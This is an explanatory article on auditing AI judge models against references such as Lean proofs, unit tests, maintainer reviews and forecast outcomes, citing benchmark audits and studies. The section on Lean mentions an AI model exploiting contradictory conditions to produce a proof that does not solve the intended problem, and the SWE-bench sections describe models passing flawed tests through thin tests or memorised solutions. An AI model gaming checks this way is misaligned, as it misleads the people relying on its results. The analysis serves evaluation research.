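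Unlike an answer key, a proof checker doesn't require anyone to know the solution in advance. This matters because AI agents now solve problems that no person has solved. Chandra and colleagues give two examples, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and the "dying percolation conjecture" about random networks, and cite formal proofs of both.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In ordinary arithmetic, subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 always gives back the original number. In Lean, this is false for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they include no negative numbers and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. Adding 1 then gives 1. Someone who overlooks this convention can turn a true claim into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one.

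A statement can also include contradictory conditions, such as requiring a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. Any conclusion follows from such conditions, so Lean will accept a valid proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. An AI model that tries thousands of approaches may well find this shortcut. An auditor who then counts the original problem as solved has made a false accept.

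Epoch AI faced this risk when it built FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems for which AI models must write proofs in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written formal statements for 50 of them, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch says those 18 are fairly simple and have passed an initial review, but warns that they may contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts. Checking one statement is far less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

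Lean is less useful for showing that a proof is wrong. Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them before Lean can check them. If the translation fails Lean's check, the original proof may have a real gap, or the translator may have made a mistake or left out a step that any mathematician would accept. An auditor testing a judge of written proofs can therefore trust a successful check of a faithful translation, but should have an expert look at the failures before labelling those proofs wrong.

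## Unit tests as the reference

A bug can be fixed correctly in many ways, so an answer key is of little use for auditing an AI judge of code. Auditors instead run the code against unit tests. The result depends on what the tests check rather than on anyone's opinion of the code.

### How a test result becomes a label

A unit test checks a program only on the inputs the test supplies. For a function that sorts a list, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A function that passes this test may still fail on an empty list or a list with repeated numbers.

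SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark that grades AI models this way. Each task starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source projects. The project's developers have already resolved the issue, and the benchmark reuses the tests they wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other group passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. An AI agent sees the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

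The auditor shows the judge model the issue and the patch, asks whether the patch resolves the issue, and compares the judge's verdict with the test result.

### Thin tests and strict tests

Tests that cover too few cases cause false accepts. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, has to pass a database password to another program as text. A correct patch converts the password to text in case it is a number, but the original test tried only "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed. All 25 failed when the researchers added a test with a password that wasn't text.

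Strict tests cause false rejects. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives another example from Django. The issue reports that a date field crashes when it receives an extremely large year, month or day. The test requires the code to return "0-0-0" for such dates, a value the issue never mentions. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the code already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

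An audit based on these tests would count a judge as wrong for rejecting any of the 25 password patches and for accepting the good date patch.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They then reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers found and corrected overly strict new tests in 53 tasks. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683 (15.2%).

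Some researchers look for inputs on which an agent's patch behaves differently from the developers' patch. *SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% of passing patches this way. But a difference isn't always a mistake, because the issue may not specify the correct behavior. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a similar check, PatchDiff, which flagged 260 of 877 passing patches. Researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide on the other 51. If that sample is typical, the check found mistakes in between 8% and 28% of all passing patches, depending on how many of the undecided patches are wrong.

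Asking a model to write better tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluated model-written tests for 619 tasks. In the best setup, the tests accepted the developers' own patch on 59.3% of tasks, but on only 9.2% did they meet all the requirements, including accepting other correct patches and rejecting wrong ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. By early 2026, scores were rising more slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

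OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. For example, the tests for one task in the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three issues, but the agent received a description of only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

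The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which o3 had failed. These tasks were more likely than others to have tests that reject correct patches, because such tests make a task hard to pass. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The audit was also unlikely to find thin tests, because models tend to pass tasks that have them.

Strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the original solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A model that fixed the problem without having seen the original solution would probably have failed the tests.

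OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

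Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the others. They were also not fully independent, because the engineers formed their own view first but could read the automated analysis before giving a final label. The reviews differed most on thin tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, but if 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound. The best model must then have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, whether through thin tests, lucky guesses or memorization.

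Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common overly strict tests are in both benchmarks, without selecting tasks for difficulty. They asked two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered yes. Among tasks that earlier evidence had clearly marked as too strict or sound, this method flagged 89% of the too-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones, though error rates could be higher on borderline tasks. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

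The researchers also checked the flags by running code. Claude loosened the tests on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed; 61% now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because a looser test lets more mistakes through. When the researchers had Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected missed a case that the original test covered.

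An auditor could use the same method to remove faulty tasks before auditing a judge. The models that flag the tasks should not be closely related to that judge.

### METR's maintainer study

An open-source project's maintainers are the programmers who decide which patches to merge into its code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had already graded.

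METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers either accepted a patch or asked for changes. They didn't have their usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the AI agents to write any.

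In the main analysis, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The published averages imply roughly these results:

| | Share of AI attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 34% |

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. To allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR treated 68% as a full score and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a merge rate of 34% became 50%. Test scores stayed the same because every human patch passes the tests. On average, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below test scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

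Dividing by 68% gives the true share of mergeable patches only if the maintainers reject every bad patch and accept good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a merge rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches are good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 47 patches. Across that range, the average gap would be between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

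Minor disagreements about whether to merge don't seem to explain the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and they rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% ready. When METR counted every patch that met this 80% threshold as a success, a lower bar than approval to merge, the AI models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and others were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had more patches that passed the tests and failed only on code quality than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

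METR also estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this only suggestive. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

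### Limits of the maintainer study

The study covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so those differences could reflect how strict each person was. The two scikit-learn maintainers split the patches between them, so this study, unlike those of lawyers and physicians, can't report how often two experts agree. The 68% is a partial substitute, but it reflects both inconsistency and any change in a project's standards since the original merge.

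The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, because those changes were already in their projects. If recognising a patch made them more likely to accept it, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

To check the assumption that maintainers would reject patches that fail the tests, METR had maintainers review 31 such patches covering 27 issues. The maintainers considered a failing patch valid for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the evidence that strict tests are common, but METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and one issue in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. A maintainer might also reject a working patch for poor style, which would hide the test's mistake.

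Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write patches that maintainers would merge. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and the gap could differ for current ones.

### Faulty tests, noisy maintainers or different standards

The 35-point gap between test scores and merge rates probably comes from a combination of mistakes in the tests, noise in the maintainers' decisions, and a difference in what the two references measure.

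METR's adjustment attributes about 11 of the 35 points to noise. After the adjustment, about 42% of passing patches were not good enough to merge. The tests wrongly accepted some of these, which didn't fix the issue or broke something else. If a fifth of passing patches are wrong, as Yu and colleagues found, thin tests would explain about half of the 42%. This estimate is rough because the patches they studied came from other agents and a wider range of projects.

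The rest would be patches that work but that maintainers wouldn't want in their project. Neither reference has to be wrong about these, because the tests check whether a patch works, and a maintainer also considers whether other programmers can understand and change it later.

The right reference therefore depends on the judge's job. A judge asked whether a patch fixes a bug shouldn't lose points for accepting clumsy code that works. If the judge decides which patches a company merges, or its scores train another model, the audit should include code quality. An auditor can build either reference from the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches, counting only rejections for broken or ineffective code to assess function, or all rejections to assess mergeability.

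Another option is to ask maintainers to write down their standards in advance. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, grades patches by criteria from open-source maintainers. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Applying the same criteria to every patch reduces noise, but the criteria still reflect the maintainers' opinions about good code.

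### Juries of judges for database queries

Running code can show how often judge models make each kind of mistake. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) did this for SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. Six models each wrote one query for each of 82 questions about an online shop, for a total of 492 queries. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same result as a human-written query on ten different databases. Using ten makes a lucky match less likely. For example, a query that counts orders instead of customers still gives the right number on a database where every customer has ordered exactly once.

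The same six models then served as judges. Each received the question, the database structure and the query, and classified the query as correct or incorrect. The juries were all possible combinations of one to six judges, and a jury accepted a query only if all its members did.

Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Ullah and Serwadda score each jury with Youden's J, which is the share of correct queries it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. The best single judge scored just under 0.4.

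The best juries of two or three judges did slightly better, still accepting nearly all the correct queries but somewhat less than 60% of the wrong ones. If two judges each accept 60% of wrong queries and their mistakes are independent, both should accept the same wrong query only 36% of the time. The small improvement suggests the judges often missed the same errors. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

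A jury that accepts nearly all correct queries can also accept many wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 queries are correct, and a jury accepts 95% of the correct ones and 55% of the wrong ones. It accepts 76 correct queries and 11 wrong ones, so about one in eight accepted queries is wrong.

Adding a judge can also make a jury worse. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) used human labels to audit judges of SQL queries in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*. When they required a weak judge and a stronger one to agree, kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.63 for the stronger judge alone. The stronger judge was right on 142 of the 154 queries where the two disagreed.

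The same study shows how a reference based on executed code can be wrong. On the finance part of BIRD, a public set of database questions, the researchers concluded that 27 of the 106 reference queries written by experts were wrong. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of these. One question asks for the oldest person, but the reference query returns the youngest. Running that query on more databases would still give the wrong label. The researchers examined only the queries that at least one judge had flagged, so there may be more errors.

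### Judges of whole patches

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used SWE-bench tests to audit three judges on 8,743 patches from 35 agent setups attempting the same 250 issues. The judges saw the issue and the patch but couldn't run the code or read the rest of the project. Li calculated error rates separately for each setup, and the table gives their median and range.

| Judge | Failing patches accepted: median (range) | Passing patches rejected: median |
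|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8% to 95%) | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10% to 90%) | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2% to 69%) | 22% |

On the same tasks, the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than failing patches from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. This can exaggerate progress. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that passed the tests rose by 4 points, but the judges' acceptance rates rose by 10 to 16 points. A judge's error rates on one model's patches therefore may not apply to the next model's.

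Judges of smaller pieces of code often make the opposite mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently rejected correct short programs. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini received both the code and its unit tests, and its verdicts matched the test results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Some of its rejections of passing functions may have been correct, since incomplete tests can miss bugs.

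Li tried to find out how many of the judges' apparent mistakes were really mistakes in the tests. Another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 489 patches with access to the developers' own patch and the tests, but not to the test results or the judges' verdicts.

| Test result | Judges' verdict | GPT-5.5 disputed the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Most accepted | 41 of 175 (23%) |
| Pass | Most rejected | 86 of 175 (49%) |
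| Fail | All rejected | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Pass | All accepted | 2 of 70 (3%) |

The sample includes patches on which the judges and the tests agreed, so it avoids the main bias of re-checking only disagreements. If the results are correct, the tests were wrong to pass about half of the passing patches that most judges rejected. Correcting for the disputed results changed the judges' rates of accepting bad patches only slightly, from an average of 61% to 57% for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the judges, and no engineers have yet reviewed these patches independently.

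Auditors can limit the effect of faulty tests by reporting a judge's agreement with the tests on two sets of tasks, one containing all tasks and one containing only those whose tests have survived a review. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, similarly proposes that published rankings of coding agents include a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. If agreement is much higher on the second set, faulty tests probably caused many of the judge's apparent mistakes, although those tasks may also be easier to judge.

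## Forecasts and experiments whose results come later

Unit tests and answer keys usually exist before an audit begins, so a model may have seen them in its training data. Neither a model nor a human expert can have seen a result that doesn't exist yet. If an AI judge and an expert both compare two election forecasts in October, they can't have copied their verdicts from the November count.

### Why an unknown result is a strong reference

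The auditor records the judge's verdicts, waits for the results and compares the two. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI forecasting, uses only questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are due. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) hides the outcome of each experiment in chemistry, materials science, biology or medicine until a model has committed to a prediction. This is less secure than waiting for a result, because a hidden result can leak.

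An unknown result also reduces the problem of shared mistakes, because a confident, well-written forecast doesn't make the event more likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents working in teams, took its questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. One reason was that no judge can influence how those questions turn out.

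### The Brier score and the role of luck

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes/no question, let f be the forecast probability and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. The score is "strictly proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

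Suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.8. One forecaster says 0.8 and the crowd says 0.6.

| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Crowd at 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The forecast of 0.8 does better by 0.04 on average, but it scores worse than the crowd's forecast on one question in five. A judge that correctly preferred it every time would therefore match the results on only 80% of such questions. Even an exactly recorded outcome is a noisy measure of which forecast was better, so a single outcome can't show whether a single judgment was right.

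Luck averages out over many questions. After ten questions like this one, the better forecaster has a 68% chance of being ahead, a 20% chance of a tie and a 12% chance of being behind. The better forecaster needs about 125 questions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead, or about 660 if the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.6 and the true chance is 0.7. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of forecasts to explain why tests of forecasting need so many questions.

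These numbers are valid only if the questions are unrelated, and often they are not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a September 2024 test set of questions about politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well on the whole set if that candidate wins, and may beat a forecaster who gave honest probabilities. A hundred questions that depend on one election provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods.

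Brier scores also depend on how predictable the questions are. A forecaster who knows only how often such events happen will average 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance and 0.25 on events with a 50% chance. An auditor should therefore compare forecasts on the same questions, for example by subtracting each forecaster's score from the crowd's.

Experimental results also depend partly on luck. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI models choose and predict machine-learning experiments, ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. The results varied enough between runs that even an ideal predictor would miss by at least a fifth of the typical difference between experiments. If two methods perform almost equally well, the worse one may score higher when each is run only once.

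### Do good explanations go with accurate forecasts?

Many AI judges grade reasoning, and forecasting tournaments let researchers check those grades against what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used 55,463 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters answered 368 yes/no questions on politics, economics and security, and wrote their reasons, usually in a few dozen words.

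GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation and looked for 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics about past events, or oversimplification. It scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for some evidence or 2 for clear evidence. The researchers combined the scores into a composite, using a regression to choose the weights that best predicted accuracy, and tested the composite on forecasts the regression hadn't used. They measured each forecast's accuracy as the recent crowd's Brier score minus the forecast's own, with the median of the last 11 forecasts on the question serving as the crowd's forecast.

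The composite correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.06 for older text-analysis methods. The best sign was a probability that fitted the explanation, and the worst was extreme confidence. The composite was more useful for finding bad forecasts than the best ones, because accuracy rose steeply across the lowest-scoring third of forecasts and only slightly above that.

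Luck keeps all correlations of this kind low, so 0.19 is less weak than it looks. In a related analysis, forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts in the next season, but 0.70 with their accuracy over that whole season. For the composite, the two correlations were 0.16 and 0.55. The season-long measure also depends on how many questions people answered, so a steady habit of taking part may explain some of the increase.

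### Human ratings of the same explanations

Other forecasters in the tournament had rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the explanations from 1 to 5, averaging about 11 ratings per explanation. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the composite, then repeated the comparison on forecasts from a later study. The table shows correlations with accuracy.

| | Model-based composite | Human ratings |
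|---|---|---|
| Tournament: 5,190 single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament: 141 forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study: 42,809 single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study: 2,221 forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, human ratings rose with length, as crowd votes often do. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Raters also paid little attention to extreme confidence, the clearest warning sign of a bad forecast.

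A judge could therefore do well in an audit against these ratings without recognising accurate forecasts. When the researchers fitted a model to the human ratings instead of to events, using the same patterns and length, its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.74. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared its own judge of forecasting explanations with human ratings for 170 events and found an average difference of 0.42 points on a five-point scale. This is evidence that the judge scores explanations much as people do, but an auditor would have to compare its scores with the events to learn whether they predict accuracy.

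The composite had advantages over the human raters in the tournament comparison of 0.23 with 0.07. Its weights came from the outcomes of the first three seasons, while the raters followed a checklist from forecasting training and had no such tuning. The result therefore doesn't show that a model simply asked to grade the reasoning would beat people. GPT-4o was also given the forecast probability. The raters weren't, so they couldn't check whether it fitted the explanation, which was the pattern with the largest weight in the main analysis. GPT-4o also had training data up to October 2023, which may have included the outcomes of the events.

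The later study removes this last concern, because its questions resolved in the summer of 2025. The researchers applied the weights from the tournament without refitting them. On single forecasts, people did slightly better than the composite, even though their ratings again rose with length (0.53). These raters had scored how much each explanation helped them update their own forecasts, which may be a better question than how well it followed a checklist. The difference between people and the composite (0.19 versus 0.16) is statistically significant by a standard test that treats every forecast as independent. But all 42,809 explanations concern the same 24 questions, so a different set of questions could reverse the order.

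The composite was clearly better than the ratings at identifying accurate forecasters in the later study. To test whether a judge can recognise good forecasters, an auditor should average the judge's scores over many forecasts by each person, which removes much of the luck.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts also grade research ideas before anyone has tried them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such grades hold up once the ideas are tried. They took 43 ideas about prompting language models that experts had scored in an earlier study. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

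Each of 43 researchers chose preferred topics, received a random idea from those topics and spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out. They could change details of the experiment but not the main method. 58 reviewers scored the resulting papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced the idea. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
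|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points. Scores for the human ideas fell by 0.6 points overall and hardly changed on the other measures. The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards, though the final difference was too small to be statistically significant with 43 ideas.

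The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see the results and noticed problems such as missing comparisons and high computing requirements. The researchers had also replaced the human evaluations proposed in six AI ideas with automatic ones, but the AI ideas still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues excluded these six.

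Early scores also predicted later scores poorly. Across the four measures, the correlations between the two ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of at least 0.4, and inconsistent reviewers would make any real relation look weaker. The study therefore can't rule out that experts are moderately able to pick good ideas in advance.

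The later scores were also expert opinions. Carrying out an idea can't settle how novel or exciting it is. The effectiveness score is closer to a checkable outcome because reviewers based it on how the method had performed against existing ones, but they still had to judge how much an improvement mattered.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used measured results instead. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from Papers with Code, a website that listed results on AI benchmarks, and asked models which method in each pair had scored higher. GPT-5 chose correctly on 61.1% of the test pairs, and a much smaller model that they had trained on other pairs reached 77.1%. As with the composite score for forecasts, training on outcomes seems to have helped a lot. However, the results were already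 published and the researchers had only removed them from the descriptions, so either model could have seen some of them in its original training.

These findings matter for audits that use experts' opinions of untested ideas. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers who compared research proposals. It tested 14 AI judges, which agreed with the experts between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, and concludes that the judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. But if experts' preferences among untested proposals only weakly predict results, a judge that disagrees with them might be better at picking proposals that work. Settling this would require carrying out some of the proposals.

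Experts may know when to trust their own predictions. In *SciPredict* (2026), domain experts predicted the outcomes of natural science experiments and rated how feasible each outcome was to predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most feasible to predict and 5% of those they considered infeasible. An auditor who can't wait for a result could ask experts for such ratings and give more weight to the predictions they consider feasible.

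### Delay and leaked answers

Results can take longer to arrive than a judge stays in use. Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts from seven days to ten years ahead. Until a prediction-market question resolves, they score forecasts by their distance from the market's latest crowd forecast. This gives an early estimate of accuracy, but the reference is still an opinion, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can score well by copying the market price. Researchers can also check immediately whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

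A common way to avoid the delay is backtesting, or asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. Because the outcomes are already known, they can leak to the model. It may have read about an event in training, even if the event happened after the training cutoff date that its developer publishes. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, when the official cutoff was October. The model then described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November, though it could have guessed this because newspapers had already discussed a possible November meeting.

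Search engines also leak answers. A page can change after its listed publication date, and today's ranking software may favour pages that became important only later. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The usual test for leakage checks whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this test is unreliable. They gave five leading models questions that all resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions, because training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after training than about many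 months later.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give a 0.4 chance to an event that later happened. Its Brier score, the squared error of the forecast, would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie confirmed that small leaks matter. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from the documents for one copy. Training on one document that stated a question's outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01 on average. Training on 64 such documents improved it by 0.063, which is more than the 0.04 by which the better forecaster beat the crowd in the earlier example. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, where an auditor most wants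 to see skill.

They also looked for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoffs of several commercial models, using other models' forecasts for comparison. They found one for GPT-5.5, estimated at 0.078, and no significant change for the others. The smallest effect the tests could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and the date tested, so the other models may still have some leakage.

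A judge with access to the outcome can grade forecasts with hindsight, giving high marks to whichever one came closer. An auditor can prevent this by collecting the judge's verdicts before the event. An auditor who has to use past events should choose ones that happened after the judge's release and give the judge no access to search.

### Deciding what happened

Someone must also decide whether the event fits the wording of the question. Forecasters call this resolving the question, and it can depend on opinion. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a prediction market about Iran in which the price of "yes" fell almost to zero. Most traders believed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet didn't meet the market's criteria, but the market resolved to "yes". The traders knew what had happened but were wrong about how someone would interpret the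 rules. An audit based on this market would have penalised a judge for reading the rules as most traders did.

Many tests now use AI models to resolve questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, gave its own verdict when they disagreed. An experienced forecaster then checked 100 random questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. Two had the wrong answer, and another two should have been annulled because nobody could settle them properly. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on the forecasting website Metaculus.

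The agents sometimes all agreed on a wrong answer, and the estimate includes these mistakes because the checker looked at random questions. The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with proving that some little-known event had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened.

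Even a small error rate greatly increases the number of questions an audit needs. In the example with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6, suppose that a resolver reverses 5% of the outcomes at random. The better forecaster's average lead falls from 0.04 to 0.028, and the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of a significant result rises from about 125 to about 280.

An automatic resolver is itself a judge model, so the auditor should use one from a different model family than the judge being audited and have a person check a random sample of its resolutions.

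### Questions that can resolve

Auditors can use only questions that have resolved by the date of the test, and this selection can give away answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a test in 2025 includes it as a resolved question, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the answers in one earlier test set and at least 10% in another could be deduced by similar reasoning. To prevent this, an auditor can include only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

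Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Some are also so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

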